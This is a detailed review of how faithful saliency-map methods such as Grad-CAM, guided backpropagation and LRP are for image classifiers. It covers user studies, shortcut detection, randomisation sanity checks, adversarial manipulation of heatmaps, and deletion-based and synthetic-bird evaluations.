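Selvaraju and colleagues drew boxes on ImageNet photographs in the same way as Zhou and colleagues, but with a threshold of 15% of the maximum instead of 20%. With VGG-16, Grad-CAM had a localisation error of 56.51% with one guess per photograph, against 57.20% for CAM. With five guesses, CAM did better, at 45.14% against 46.41%. Input gradients on the same network had errors of 61.12% with one guess and 51.46% with five.

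Grad-CAM's small lead with one guess seems to come from the labels, because a guess counts only if its label is also right. The retraining that CAM requires had raised VGG-16's label error from 30.38% to 33.40%. These figures imply that, among the photographs each network labelled correctly, about 64% of the CAM boxes and 62% of the Grad-CAM boxes passed. So CAM's boxes were slightly better, and Grad-CAM's real advantage is that it doesn't change the classifier or its accuracy.

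In a simpler version of the test, keeping the negative values instead of dropping them raised the one-guess error from 59.65% to 74.98%. The researchers attributed this to confusion between several objects in one photograph. That can't be the whole explanation, since a threshold at 15% of the maximum would discard negative cells anyway. Rescaling may be responsible, because if the software shifted each map to start at zero, as some groups did with CAMs, strongly negative cells would have raised the empty cells above the threshold.

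### What people could tell from the pictures

Selvaraju and colleagues also ran two studies with online workers. The first tested whether people could tell which class a visualisation was for. The researchers chose PASCAL VOC photographs with exactly two kinds of object and used four methods to make visualisations for 90 pairs of photograph and class. The 43 workers saw the visualisations without the photographs and said which of the two objects each one depicted. Each visualisation got nine answers. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44.44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone.

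That is a large improvement over a very poor baseline. Guessing between two options would be right about half the time, so Guided Grad-CAM beat chance by only 11 percentage points. Deconvolution, another way of carrying signals back to the pixels, scored 53.33% alone and 60.37% when multiplied by the Grad-CAM heatmap. The researchers note that guided backpropagation produces more attractive pictures than deconvolution, but workers did worse with it.

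The second study tested whether people could pick the stronger of two networks. VGG-16 is more accurate than AlexNet on PASCAL VOC, with a mean average precision (a standard measure for photographs that can contain several classes) of 79.09 against 69.20. The researchers used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so people could not tell the networks apart by their answers. They showed 54 workers a visualisation from each network and asked which network seemed more reliable, on a scale from −2 to +2, where positive scores favoured VGG-16. The average score was +1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and +1.00 with guided backpropagation.

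Workers could thus already pick out VGG-16 using guided backpropagation alone, and the heatmap added about a quarter of a point. The study compared only one pair of networks, and the better one also had the more convincing pictures. It did not test how workers would rate a weak network whose heatmaps fall neatly on the object, or a strong one whose heatmaps look odd.

To test faithfulness, the researchers compared heatmaps of 2,510 photographs with occlusion maps, which show how the CNN's output changes when part of the picture is covered. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps order the patches identically and 0 if their orders are unrelated, was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. Guided Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM matched the occlusion maps best, but with correlations of about 0.25, they still often differed from them on which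 patches matter.

### Words from the classifier's own filters

The 2019 journal version of the paper adds a way to produce a short text explanation from the same calculation. The weight $\alpha_k^c$ measures how much feature map $k$ matters to the class. If each feature map had a name, the names of the maps with the largest weights would form the explanation.

The names come from Network Dissection, a 2017 method. *CoSy* (2024) describes the method as using images with labels for every pixel that show each concept's region. It marks where a filter responds strongly, computes the IoU between that region and each concept's region, and names the filter after the concept with the highest IoU. Selvaraju and colleagues named the filters in the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 that classifies scenes. For each photograph, they listed the names of the five filters with the highest weights and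 the five with the lowest.

For a bookstore, the highest list included "book" and "shelf", and the lowest included "sky", "road", "water" and "car". For a waterfall, the words included "water" and "stratified". When the network wrongly labelled a picture "rope bridge", the words "water" and "bridge" reasonably explained the mistake. For a picture labelled "elevator door", the heatmap correctly marked a door, but the text left out "door" because no filter for doors had reached the minimum IoU of 0.05.

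These words can much more plausibly be called introspection than a sentence from a separate text generator, because the classifier's own gradients select them. The names are less reliable, because a minimum IoU of 0.05 is very low. A filter named "book" may respond to many other things, and the reader can't tell this from the word.

The ranking also ignores how strongly each filter responded to the photograph and uses only the weights. A filter can therefore supply a word for something barely in the picture. The problem is worse in a network that ends in average pooling, because the weights are the same for every photograph. Every picture that such a network labelled "western grebe" would get the same ten words, whether or not the bird's eye was visible. In VGG-16 the gradients vary between photographs, so the lists can vary too. Multiplying each weight by the feature map's average response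 would be a simple fix.

Selvaraju and colleagues give examples of these texts but no measurements, and the examples are scenes, for which a word like "shelf" is quite informative. Bird species need finer descriptions, such as a red eye rather than a yellow one. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) points out that Network Dissection can use only names from a fixed list, and extends the method by combining names with AND, OR and NOT. A filter could then be named something like "red AND eye", if the list contains both words.

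*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) does not need the labelled regions. It uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, to score every word in a list against every photograph in a set. It then gives each filter the word whose scores across the photographs best match the filter's responses. This makes it easy to add bird vocabulary. But the method as described averages a filter's response over the whole photograph, so a filter that responds to water could be named after a bird that is usually photographed on water.

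### Catching a classifier that uses the wrong cue

Perhaps the most persuasive use of heatmaps is to expose a classifier that gets the right answers for a bad reason. Researchers call such a model a Clever Hans, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was responding to his questioners' subtle facial expressions, and couldn't answer when he didn't see a face.

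Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 results for each word from an image search engine. The model did well on further search results but reached only 82% accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each job. Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted people's faces and hair. The researchers then counted the training photographs and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added photographs of male nurses and female doctors, kept the total number the same, and retrained the model. Accuracy rose to 90%, and in their examples the heatmaps now highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves.

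The heatmap was useful here, but it could not identify the bias by itself. A highlighted face could mean that the network relied on gender, age, glasses or a surgical mask. People had to know about gender stereotypes already to pick the right explanation, and they needed a count of the photographs to support it. The network had also labelled several female doctors as nurses and several male nurses as doctors, so someone who sorted the errors by gender could have found the problem without a heatmap.

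The horse photographs are a better case, because nobody had suspected the cue. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC: a neural network and a classifier using Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the local patterns in an image as statistics. Both recognised horses well. The heatmaps were made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the class score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, in proportion to what each input contributed. If a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The pixels' shares add up to the class score.

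For some horse photographs, the neural network's heatmap marked the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's marked the lower left corner, where a small tag named the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed it among the dataset's 9,963 images. When the researchers cut out the tag, the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score fell greatly and the neural network's hardly changed. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

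So the neural network did not rely on the famous watermark, but it did rely on another wrong cue, padding. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the photographs at the edges. Aeroplane photographs mostly have plain blue sky at their borders, and the network had learned to use the resulting padding as evidence for "aeroplane". Manual inspection of heatmaps for all 20 classes did not reveal this. Lapuschkin and colleagues found it with a program that shrinks the heatmaps of a class to a common size, groups similar ones and shows the groups to a person. Changing the padding then strongly affected the network's output.

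### When nobody knows what to look for

The aeroplane case raises the question of how often heatmaps would reveal a cue to someone who doesn't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with planted cues in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one class in each of their datasets, which contained X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, then trained CNNs on the images. They counted a network as relying on a cue if adding it to clean images of other classes changed the network's prediction to the class that had the cue in training more than 85% of the time. For comparison networks, this had to happen less than 10% of the time for every cue.

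They tested four kinds of pixel-level heatmap: input gradients, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, and integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. They did not test Grad-CAM, so the results apply to it only by analogy.

The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marks the cue and nothing else, using a similarity index that is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treat 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 as high. For images with the hospital tag, the results were:

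| Heatmap | Hands, network relies on tag | Hands, network ignores tag | Dogs, network relies on tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The heatmaps marked the tag both when the network relied on it and when the network ignored it. On the dogs, the difference between the two cases was tiny, and the input gradient matched the tag slightly better in the network that ignored it. Seeing a bright tag in one of these heatmaps therefore gives little reason to conclude anything about the network.

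The blurred background was even harder to detect. None of the four heatmaps revealed it reliably, even when the researchers knew to look for it. Real cues can also lack an obvious spot for a heatmap to mark. For example, Adebayo and colleagues cite a CNN for detecting hip fractures that relied on which type of scanner had taken the X-ray.

The researchers imitated a user who doesn't know about the tag by comparing heatmaps from the two kinds of network on images without it. They conclude that these heatmaps gave no usable warning of the tag. The evidence is less clear for three of the methods, whose heatmaps had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. That is weak on the researchers' own scale, so the faulty network's heatmaps did look different. But a user with one network has nothing to compare it with, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the image.

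They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some were warned about possible false cues. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps gave the faulty classifier a median of 3 and the sound one 4, while people who saw no explanation gave both a median of 4. The heatmaps seem to have made people a little more cautious, but not enough to reject the faulty classifier. With a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps still gave the faulty classifier a median of 3. Only the group that was warned and used TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a class score depends on a concept the user has chosen in advance.

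*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanations on the same problem and reaches a milder conclusion. According to its full title, some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues.

The horse photographs show that it can happen. It helped that the tag was visible, that it was in the photographs the researchers inspected, and that they had a second classifier whose heatmaps looked quite different. Adebayo and colleagues similarly advise confirming a suspected cue by computing heatmaps for images that contain it and for the class it goes with. Given their results for networks that ignored the tag, it would be sensible to also cut the cue out or paste it in, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did, and see whether the classification changes.

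## Tests of whether a heatmap shows what the classifier used

Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed that a classifier relied on the source tag in horse photographs by cutting the tag out. Most tests of faithfulness extend this idea. Nobody has an independent record of what a CNN used, so researchers change the weights, the pixels or the class and check whether the heatmap and the class score respond as they should.

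### Replacing the learned weights with random ones

A heatmap that explains a trained network should depend on the network's training. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took Inception v3, a CNN trained on ImageNet, and replaced its weights with random numbers, block by block, from the output back to the first layer. After each of the 17 steps, they recomputed the heatmaps and compared them with the originals. By the last step, the network retained nothing from its training that a heatmap could explain.

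Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed the test because their heatmaps changed when the researchers scrambled the network's weights. Guided backpropagation failed because its line drawing of the bird stayed the same however much of the network they scrambled. Guided Grad-CAM also failed, since it multiplies the Grad-CAM heatmap by that drawing.

Integrated gradients gave mixed results, as did a simpler method that multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. The junco in the photograph remained visible in the heatmaps after the weights in several blocks were randomized. But the signs of the pixel scores, which separate evidence for the class from evidence against it, stopped correlating with the original signs almost at once. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the photograph shows through even when the gradients are noise. If the display drops the signs, a viewer could easily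 mistake the result for a real explanation.

A companion test randomises the training labels instead of the network's weights. Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them, but learned nothing that carried over to new images. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. The Grad-CAM heatmaps changed and became more disconnected.

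The researchers compare the failing methods to edge detectors, programs that mark sharp changes in brightness without using a network. They derive why edges appear for a single-layer network. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the filter responses around it are above zero. That pattern is the same throughout a patch of plain sky but differs along the outline of a bird, so the outline shows up whatever the filter detects. The researchers only suggest that something similar happens in deep networks. An outline of the bird is also roughly what a viewer expects to see, which helps explain why guided backpropagation looked so convincing.

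Critics have since found problems with the test, starting with how to measure whether two heatmaps differ. Adebayo and colleagues used several measures, including SSIM, which compares two pictures patch by patch. On Inception v3, Grad-CAM's SSIM scores were among the highest, along with those of guided backpropagation. By SSIM alone, Grad-CAM would have failed the test too, presumably because its heatmaps are smooth blobs that resemble each other.

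*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows the opposite bias. A heatmap of pure noise gets an excellent score because two noise images have nothing in common, so their SSIM is close to its minimum. Input gradients in deep networks look a lot like noise, so they may score well partly for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

Their other objection is that randomising the weights near the output leaves much of what the network computes intact. If the early layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, whether its weights are learned or random, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake dark in both cases. Strong responses also tend to stay important. Suppose ten responses in a layer are each ten times as strong as ten others, and random weights combine them. By Binder and colleagues' theorem, when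 the strong ten add something positive, the weak ten outweigh them in only about 3% of draws. In a ResNet, a CNN with connections that copy signals past some of its layers, randomising one layer left the class scores clearly correlated with the original ones, so a heatmap that changed completely would misrepresent the network.

Binder and colleagues accept that changing the weights should change the heatmap. They would use the test only to check whether the heatmap changes at all, not to rank the methods that pass. That seems right, and guided backpropagation still fails the test when it is used this way.

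Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, dispute even that failure. A typical ImageNet photograph has one central object and little else worth responding to. A trained network and a random one may both respond to that object, in which case their similar heatmaps can both be correct. So they designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something. In one, they placed two small pictures side by side, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and let only the espresso determine the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso when the network was trained, but both pictures when its weights were random.

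Yona and Greenfeld support this mainly with example heatmaps, but the examples are clear enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the weights. They give less reason to trust the method on birds, because a CUB photograph usually shows one bird and little else, and trained and random networks gave the same heatmap for images of that kind. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that, among the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradients unmodified produce heatmaps that change when the weights are randomized. This suggests that guided backpropagation can be insensitive to the weights because it discards negative gradients.

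By 2026, researchers were using the test routinely. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small CNN to recognise 38 hand signs, and its Grad-CAM heatmaps fell on the signing hand. When Ahmed and Syfullah randomised the final stage and the classifier on top of it, the heatmaps became nearly uniform.

*Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) used networks with random weights as a control for a specific claim. The hottest point of a Grad-CAM heatmap fell on or within 5 mm of the cancer in 44% of mammograms of dense breasts, compared with 58% for other breasts. Dense tissue looks white on a mammogram, as many cancers do, so the images alone might produce such a gap. But heatmaps from the random networks showed no gap, so the gap depended on what the classifiers had learned. The choice of similarity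 measure matters much less in this kind of test.

### Moving the heatmap while the label stays

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, looked for changes to a photograph that are too small to see and move the heatmap without changing the label. They started from 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact CNN, classified correctly. Their program repeatedly nudged the pixels in whichever direction changed the heatmap most, kept every pixel value close to the original, and discarded any result with a different label. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the changes moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it, though SqueezeNet still classified the image as "trailer truck".

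Even when each pixel value was randomly raised or lowered by 8, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The heatmap kept its overall shape, so the ranking of individual pixels is much less stable than the general area the heatmap highlights. Integrated gradients were the hardest of the three main methods to attack.

Two years later, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that an attacker can choose the new heatmap freely. They adjusted the altered photograph $x'$ to make this quantity as small as possible:

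$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h(x') - h^{t} \rVert^2 + \gamma\, \lVert g(x') - g(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $h(x')$ is the heatmap of the altered photograph, $h^{t}$ is the heatmap the attacker wants, and $g$ is the network's output. The first term pulls the heatmap toward the target, the second keeps the output close to its original value, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between them. The method gave a photograph of a dog the heatmap of a cat. It turned another heatmap into a written statement that the explanation was manipulated. The researchers attacked six methods on VGG-16, including integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP, using 100 images for each. None of the classifications changed, and the outputs typically changed by about a thousandth.

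A made-up score with two pixels shows how a small change to an image can change the gradient without changing the score. Suppose the score is three times the larger pixel value. With values of 1.00 and 0.99, the score is 3, and the gradient is 3 for the first pixel and 0 for the second. Swapping the values changes each pixel by only 0.01 and leaves the score at 3, but it also swaps the gradients. A CNN has a huge number of points where the gradient changes abruptly like this, because most of its units set negative responses to zero. A small change to the image that crosses many of these points can turn the gradient in a quite different direction.

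As a remedy, Dombrowski and colleagues replace the abrupt switches with gradual ones when computing the heatmap, without changing the classifier. In the two-pixel example, a gradual switch would give each pixel about half of the gradient both before and after the swap. This smoothing largely recovered the original heatmaps for all six methods. An attacker who knows about it can target the smoothed heatmap instead, but with much less success.

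Ghorbani and colleagues themselves give the best reply to the charge that these heatmaps are unfaithful. An input gradient measures how the score responds to tiny changes at one exact set of pixel values, and it is correct both before and after the attack, as in the two-pixel example. The gradient changes because the network's sensitivity changes.

That defence upholds the method but implies that it is somewhat less useful, because a person who asks why the network answered "trailer truck" wants a reason that would still matter if the camera's noise had been slightly different. Neither group attacked Grad-CAM, so these results don't show how easily an attacker could move its heatmaps.

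An attacker can also alter the network instead of the photographs. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical argument that training can make a model's explanations look like almost anything. Real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel grids. A network's behaviour on that part determines its answers, but its gradients also depend on how the score changes just outside it, which a designer can alter without changing those answers. This hardly matters to someone checking their own bird classifier, but it matters a lot if the company that sells a classifier also supplies the heatmaps meant to prove it fair.

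### One region, two classes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a photograph of a husky with two heatmaps, one marking the evidence that the animal is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute. The two heatmaps look essentially the same. Rudin objects to the habit of showing only the heatmap for the correct label, because viewers who see the dog's face highlighted next to the word "husky" will feel that this explains something, but will lose that feeling if they also see the flute heatmap.

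Rudin's more basic point is that even a perfectly faithful heatmap doesn't show what the network did with the region it highlights. If the dog fills most of the photograph, the flute score may depend more on the dog's face than on anything else. The flute heatmap would then be correct but useless, because it wouldn't show how the network got a flute score from a dog's face.

Rudin's husky example does not generalize to all heatmaps. When a photograph contains two objects, Grad-CAM can highlight different regions for different classes, as it did with the dog and the cat. But two candidate species for a single bird are closer to Rudin's case, because the evidence for both is on the same bird, often on its head.

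The sign-language study contains a real example of this. Ahmed and Syfullah took five photographs that their network had misclassified and made two heatmaps for each, one for the correct sign and one for the sign the network had chosen. In all five, both heatmaps fell on the same hand, though the one for the correct sign was tighter around the fingers that distinguish that sign. The network also gave the wrong sign a high probability, averaging 0.81 over its 40 errors. The heatmaps helped to rule out the background as the cause of the errors, but they could not show what the network had misread about the fingers. Rudin accepts the first use, since a heatmap can show which parts of an image a classifier ignores.

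Rudin also argues that no explanation of a complicated model can be completely faithful, because a completely faithful explanation would be the same as the model and nobody would need the original. Rudin concludes that important decisions call for models that people can understand directly. A survey of such models, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), adds that different heatmap methods often disagree about the same network, so it is unclear which, if any, is right. The usual way to choose between them is to remove the parts of the image that each one marks and measure how the classifier's score changes.

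### Removing the highlighted pixels

In a deletion test, a program removes pixels from the image, starting with the most important according to the heatmap. It runs the classifier after each step and plots the probability of the class. If the heatmap is faithful, the curve drops early and the area under it is small. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a faithful heatmap gives an early rise and a large area.

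Suppose a photograph of a grebe has five patches, and the class score is the sum of their contributions: 4 for the eye, 3 for the bill, 2 for the neck, 1 for the water and 0 for the sky. A perfect heatmap ranks the patches in that order, while a poor one ranks them neck, sky, eye, water, bill. The table gives the score that remains after each patch is removed, in the order each heatmap ranks them.

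| Patches removed | Perfect heatmap, most salient first | Perfect heatmap, least salient first | Poor heatmap, most salient first | Poor heatmap, least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Average of 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 5.75 | 4.25 |

The difference between the two orders summarises the result:

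$$G = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(S_c^{\text{least}}(k) - S_c^{\text{most}}(k)\right)$$

where $S_c^{\text{least}}(k)$ and $S_c^{\text{most}}(k)$ are the class scores after removing the $k$ least or most salient patches. The perfect heatmap gets 7.5 − 2.5 = 5. The poor one gets 4.25 − 5.75 = −1.5, because the patches it calls unimportant include the bill. A random ranking would average 0. Removing the least salient patches first also leaves the same pictures as an insertion test with the same filling, only in reverse order, so this difference combines deletion and insertion in one number.

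Ahmed and Syfullah ran both tests on 200 photographs of hand signs. They compared Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights each position of a feature map separately and produces more compact heatmaps. Grad-CAM++ highlighted the fingers, while Grad-CAM highlighted the whole hand and a little of the area around it. Grad-CAM was more faithful on both tests, although most people would probably prefer the sharper heatmaps from Grad-CAM++. The area under the deletion curve was 0.081 for Grad-CAM, 0.110 for Grad-CAM++ and 0.211 for a random ranking. The corresponding areas under the insertion curve were 0.888, 0.774 and 0.605.

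Their explanation is that the network relies on the whole hand, so a heatmap confined to the fingers leaves out part of what it uses. They also dimmed everything outside the heatmap, and the network's confidence fell by 97% with Grad-CAM++ and 54% with Grad-CAM. This test favours heatmaps that cover more of the picture. The deletion and insertion curves are better evidence because they depend only on how each method ranks the pixels, and the same number of pixels is removed or inserted for each method. However, these results come from one small network, and they could reverse for a classifier that relied on the fingertips.

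### What to put in the hole

A CNN needs a value at every position, so a program can't remove pixels from a photograph without replacing them, for example by painting them black. A grebe with black squares on its head is unlike anything the network saw in training, and the score may drop for that reason alone, whatever the squares cover.

In the grebe example, suppose every black patch lowers the score by one extra point, regardless of what it hides. The most-salient-first curves of both the perfect heatmap and the poor one then look better than they should. The difference $G$ is still 5 for the perfect heatmap, because the extra drop is the same in both orders and cancels out. This is a good reason to compare the two orders. The comparison doesn't help if a single black patch is enough to ruin the score, because every order then gives the same result.

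That is close to what Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found with breast MRI scans. They ran deletion tests on a transformer that sorts scans into those with no lesion, a benign one or a malignant one, and they varied only what replaced the removed patches. Apart from painting them black or white, they tried the darkest value in the scan itself. They also tried attention masking, which leaves a patch out of the transformer's calculation altogether and so needs no replacement. Lower values are better:

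| Order of removal | Black | White | Scan's darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, Grad-CAM hardly beats a random order, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With attention masking, both are clearly better than random. Poolpol and colleagues emphasise that the ranking of the methods depends on the replacement, but the changes at the top, between Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout (a method made for transformers), are too small to mean much because their confidence intervals always overlap. The more reliable finding is that a bad replacement can make a useful heatmap look worthless.

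Surprisingly, HiResCAM did worse than Grad-CAM here under every replacement, although its inventors intended it to be more faithful. It multiplies each cell of a feature map by that cell's own gradient instead of the average gradient, which would fix the problem in the earlier example, where a cell that counts against the class appears to support it. The classifier was right on only 57% of the 116 test scans and was not a CNN, so this is weak evidence about bird classifiers. It does suggest that a method whose formula looks better still needs testing.

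In the same experiment, Poolpol and colleagues tested how much class information matters by averaging the Grad-CAM heatmaps over the three classes, so that they showed what the network responds to in general. They also used the size of the gradients without their signs. With attention masking, the area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 for a random order. Most of Grad-CAM's advantage in this test therefore came from using information about a particular class.

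An ordinary CNN can't use attention masking, so researchers have looked for other ways to avoid strange pictures. ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deletes the most salient pixels from the training images and trains a new classifier on what is left, so that images with missing pixels are familiar to it. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) explains that if the heatmaps marked the informative parts, the new classifier's accuracy should drop sharply as more pixels are deleted. The two methods in that paper passed, but Poolpol and colleagues recount that the original ROAR benchmark found several other methods close to a random ranking.

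ROAR takes a lot of computation, because every method and every share of deleted pixels requires new training. It also tests a different network from the one that needs explaining. Suppose the original classifier identified grebes by the red eye, and a faithful heatmap marked the eye. A new classifier trained on images with the eye deleted can learn to use the bill instead. If its accuracy stays high, ROAR gives the faithful heatmap a poor score. The shape of the deleted area can also reveal the class, since a blank in the shape of a long neck is still good evidence for a grebe. ROAR therefore measures whether the marked pixels contain information that is hard to replace, which is useful to know but doesn't establish whether the original classifier used those pixels.

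ROAD, short for "remove and debias", keeps the original network and fills the removed pixels with values interpolated from their neighbours. For example, it replaces a bird's eye with a patch of head-coloured feathers. This works best for small regions. If the whole bird is removed, the filling will be a blurred stretch of water, which may be nearly as unlike the network's training images as a black square.

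Jaheen applied ROAD to the mammograms, using three kinds of CNN and three kinds of heatmap and removing between 1% and 20% of the breast's pixels. As in the grebe example, the measure was the difference between the two removal orders. It was above zero in 94% to 99% of the images, so the heatmaps nearly always contained some information about the classifier, though zero is a low threshold. Yet the hottest point of Grad-CAM missed about half of the cancers in the localisation tests, so a heatmap can miss the cancer and still mark pixels that the classifier uses.

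A further test supports that reading. Jaheen filled in the cancer, then other regions of the same shape, and compared how far the classifiers' scores fell. The classifiers relied less on the cancer in dense breasts, where the heatmaps also missed it more often. Some of the heatmaps that missed the cancer therefore probably showed correctly that the classifier had relied on something else. A radiologist who blamed the heatmap would have missed the more serious fault in the classifier.

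Deletion tests don't always give the same result as the random-weight test. Binder and colleagues tested heatmap methods on three CNNs and 1,000 ImageNet photographs by replacing the 30 highest-scoring patches of each image with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation clearly beat input gradients and integrated gradients, although it had failed the random-weight test and input gradients had passed. Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, likewise found that guided backpropagation had the best mathematical scores of three methods, but Grad-CAM helped the people in their study most.

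These results are compatible because a method that traces an object's prominent edges will mark pixels that nearly any classifier needs. Blurring those pixels will lower the classifier's score even if the method would have produced the same heatmap for another network. Passing a deletion test shows that the marked region matters to this classifier. To show that the heatmap would have been different if the classifier had used something else, a researcher also needs to change the classifier.

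### Birds with removable parts

All these ways of removing pixels are substitutes for imagining the same bird without its beak, as a birder could. In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) built a dataset of computer-drawn birds whose parts can be removed. They designed 4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings, which give 2,592 combinations, and randomly picked 50 of these as species. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, with varied viewpoints, lighting and background objects. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

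The program can redraw any image without one of the bird's parts, leaving no hole to fill. The training images also include birds with missing parts, so a test image of a bird without a beak resembles images the network was trained on. If the remaining parts fit several species, the network learns to give those species equal probability. The method can only test networks trained this way.

To compare different kinds of explanation, the researchers convert each one into an importance for every part, usually by adding up the heatmap's values within the part. They then remove the parts one at a time and record how far the class score falls. In a made-up case, the score falls by 4 without the beak, 3 without the eyes, 2 without the wings, 1 without the tail and 0 without the feet. The heatmap puts 40% of its total on the wings, 25% on the beak, 20% on the tail, 10% on the eyes and 5% on the feet.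 The rank correlation $\rho$ between the two orders is 0.5. Hesse and colleagues rescale it so that scores run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{correctness} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\rho = 0.75$$

A score of 0.5 on this scale means no relation. The example heatmap loses points mainly because it gives too little importance to the eyes, which are small, and too much to the wings, which are large.

They measured two other qualities. Completeness is high if the marked parts are enough to keep the classification, removing them changes it, and the explanation doesn't mark irrelevant parts. Contrastivity is a numerical version of Rudin's husky test. The researchers picked two wrong species that each share two parts with the bird in the picture, a different two for each species. They then checked whether the heatmap for each species favours the parts that species shares with the bird. The overall score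 is the average of the scores for the three qualities.

BagNet ranked first among 24 combinations of network and explanation method. This CNN classifies small patches of the image separately and adds up the results, so a heatmap describes it almost exactly, much as a CAM describes the last step of its network. A version of LRP adapted for transformers ranked second. Of the methods that work on any network, integrated gradients did best on average. LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the image, was about as complete as integrated gradients but poor at showing how much each part mattered.

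Grad-CAM worked better on the two CNNs than on the transformer. It tended to leave out relevant parts, probably because its heatmap is coarse and the bird's eyes and feet are small. The methods that work on any network all scored higher on VGG-16 than on the newer ResNet-50. Some of them also ranked differently on the two networks, so a method's rank on one CNN does not reliably predict its rank on another.

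Every method was weak on correctness. They were fairly good at finding the parts that mattered but bad at ranking them by importance. Hesse and colleagues suggest that a heatmap may be too crude a summary of what the network computes.

Part of the problem may also be how the test measures importance. Removing one part at a time works only if the parts act independently, which the researchers acknowledge they assume. Only 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations of parts are species, so the other four parts will usually still identify the bird. The test can therefore miss redundant evidence, as occlusion maps do, and the "true" order of the parts may depend on small differences. The birds are also much simpler than real ones, so a method that does well on them could still struggle with the brown sparrows in CUB.

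Tests on the dataset found clearer failures in two methods that try to explain more than location. One of them, ProtoPNet, is a classifier that justifies its answer by pairing a patch of the new image with a similar-looking patch from a training image. Of 1,000 such pairs, only 510 had any bird part in common. The patch from the new image touched none of the five bird parts defined in the dataset in 26.3% of cases, and it included four or five of them in 18.5%, which does little to narrow down the relevant part.

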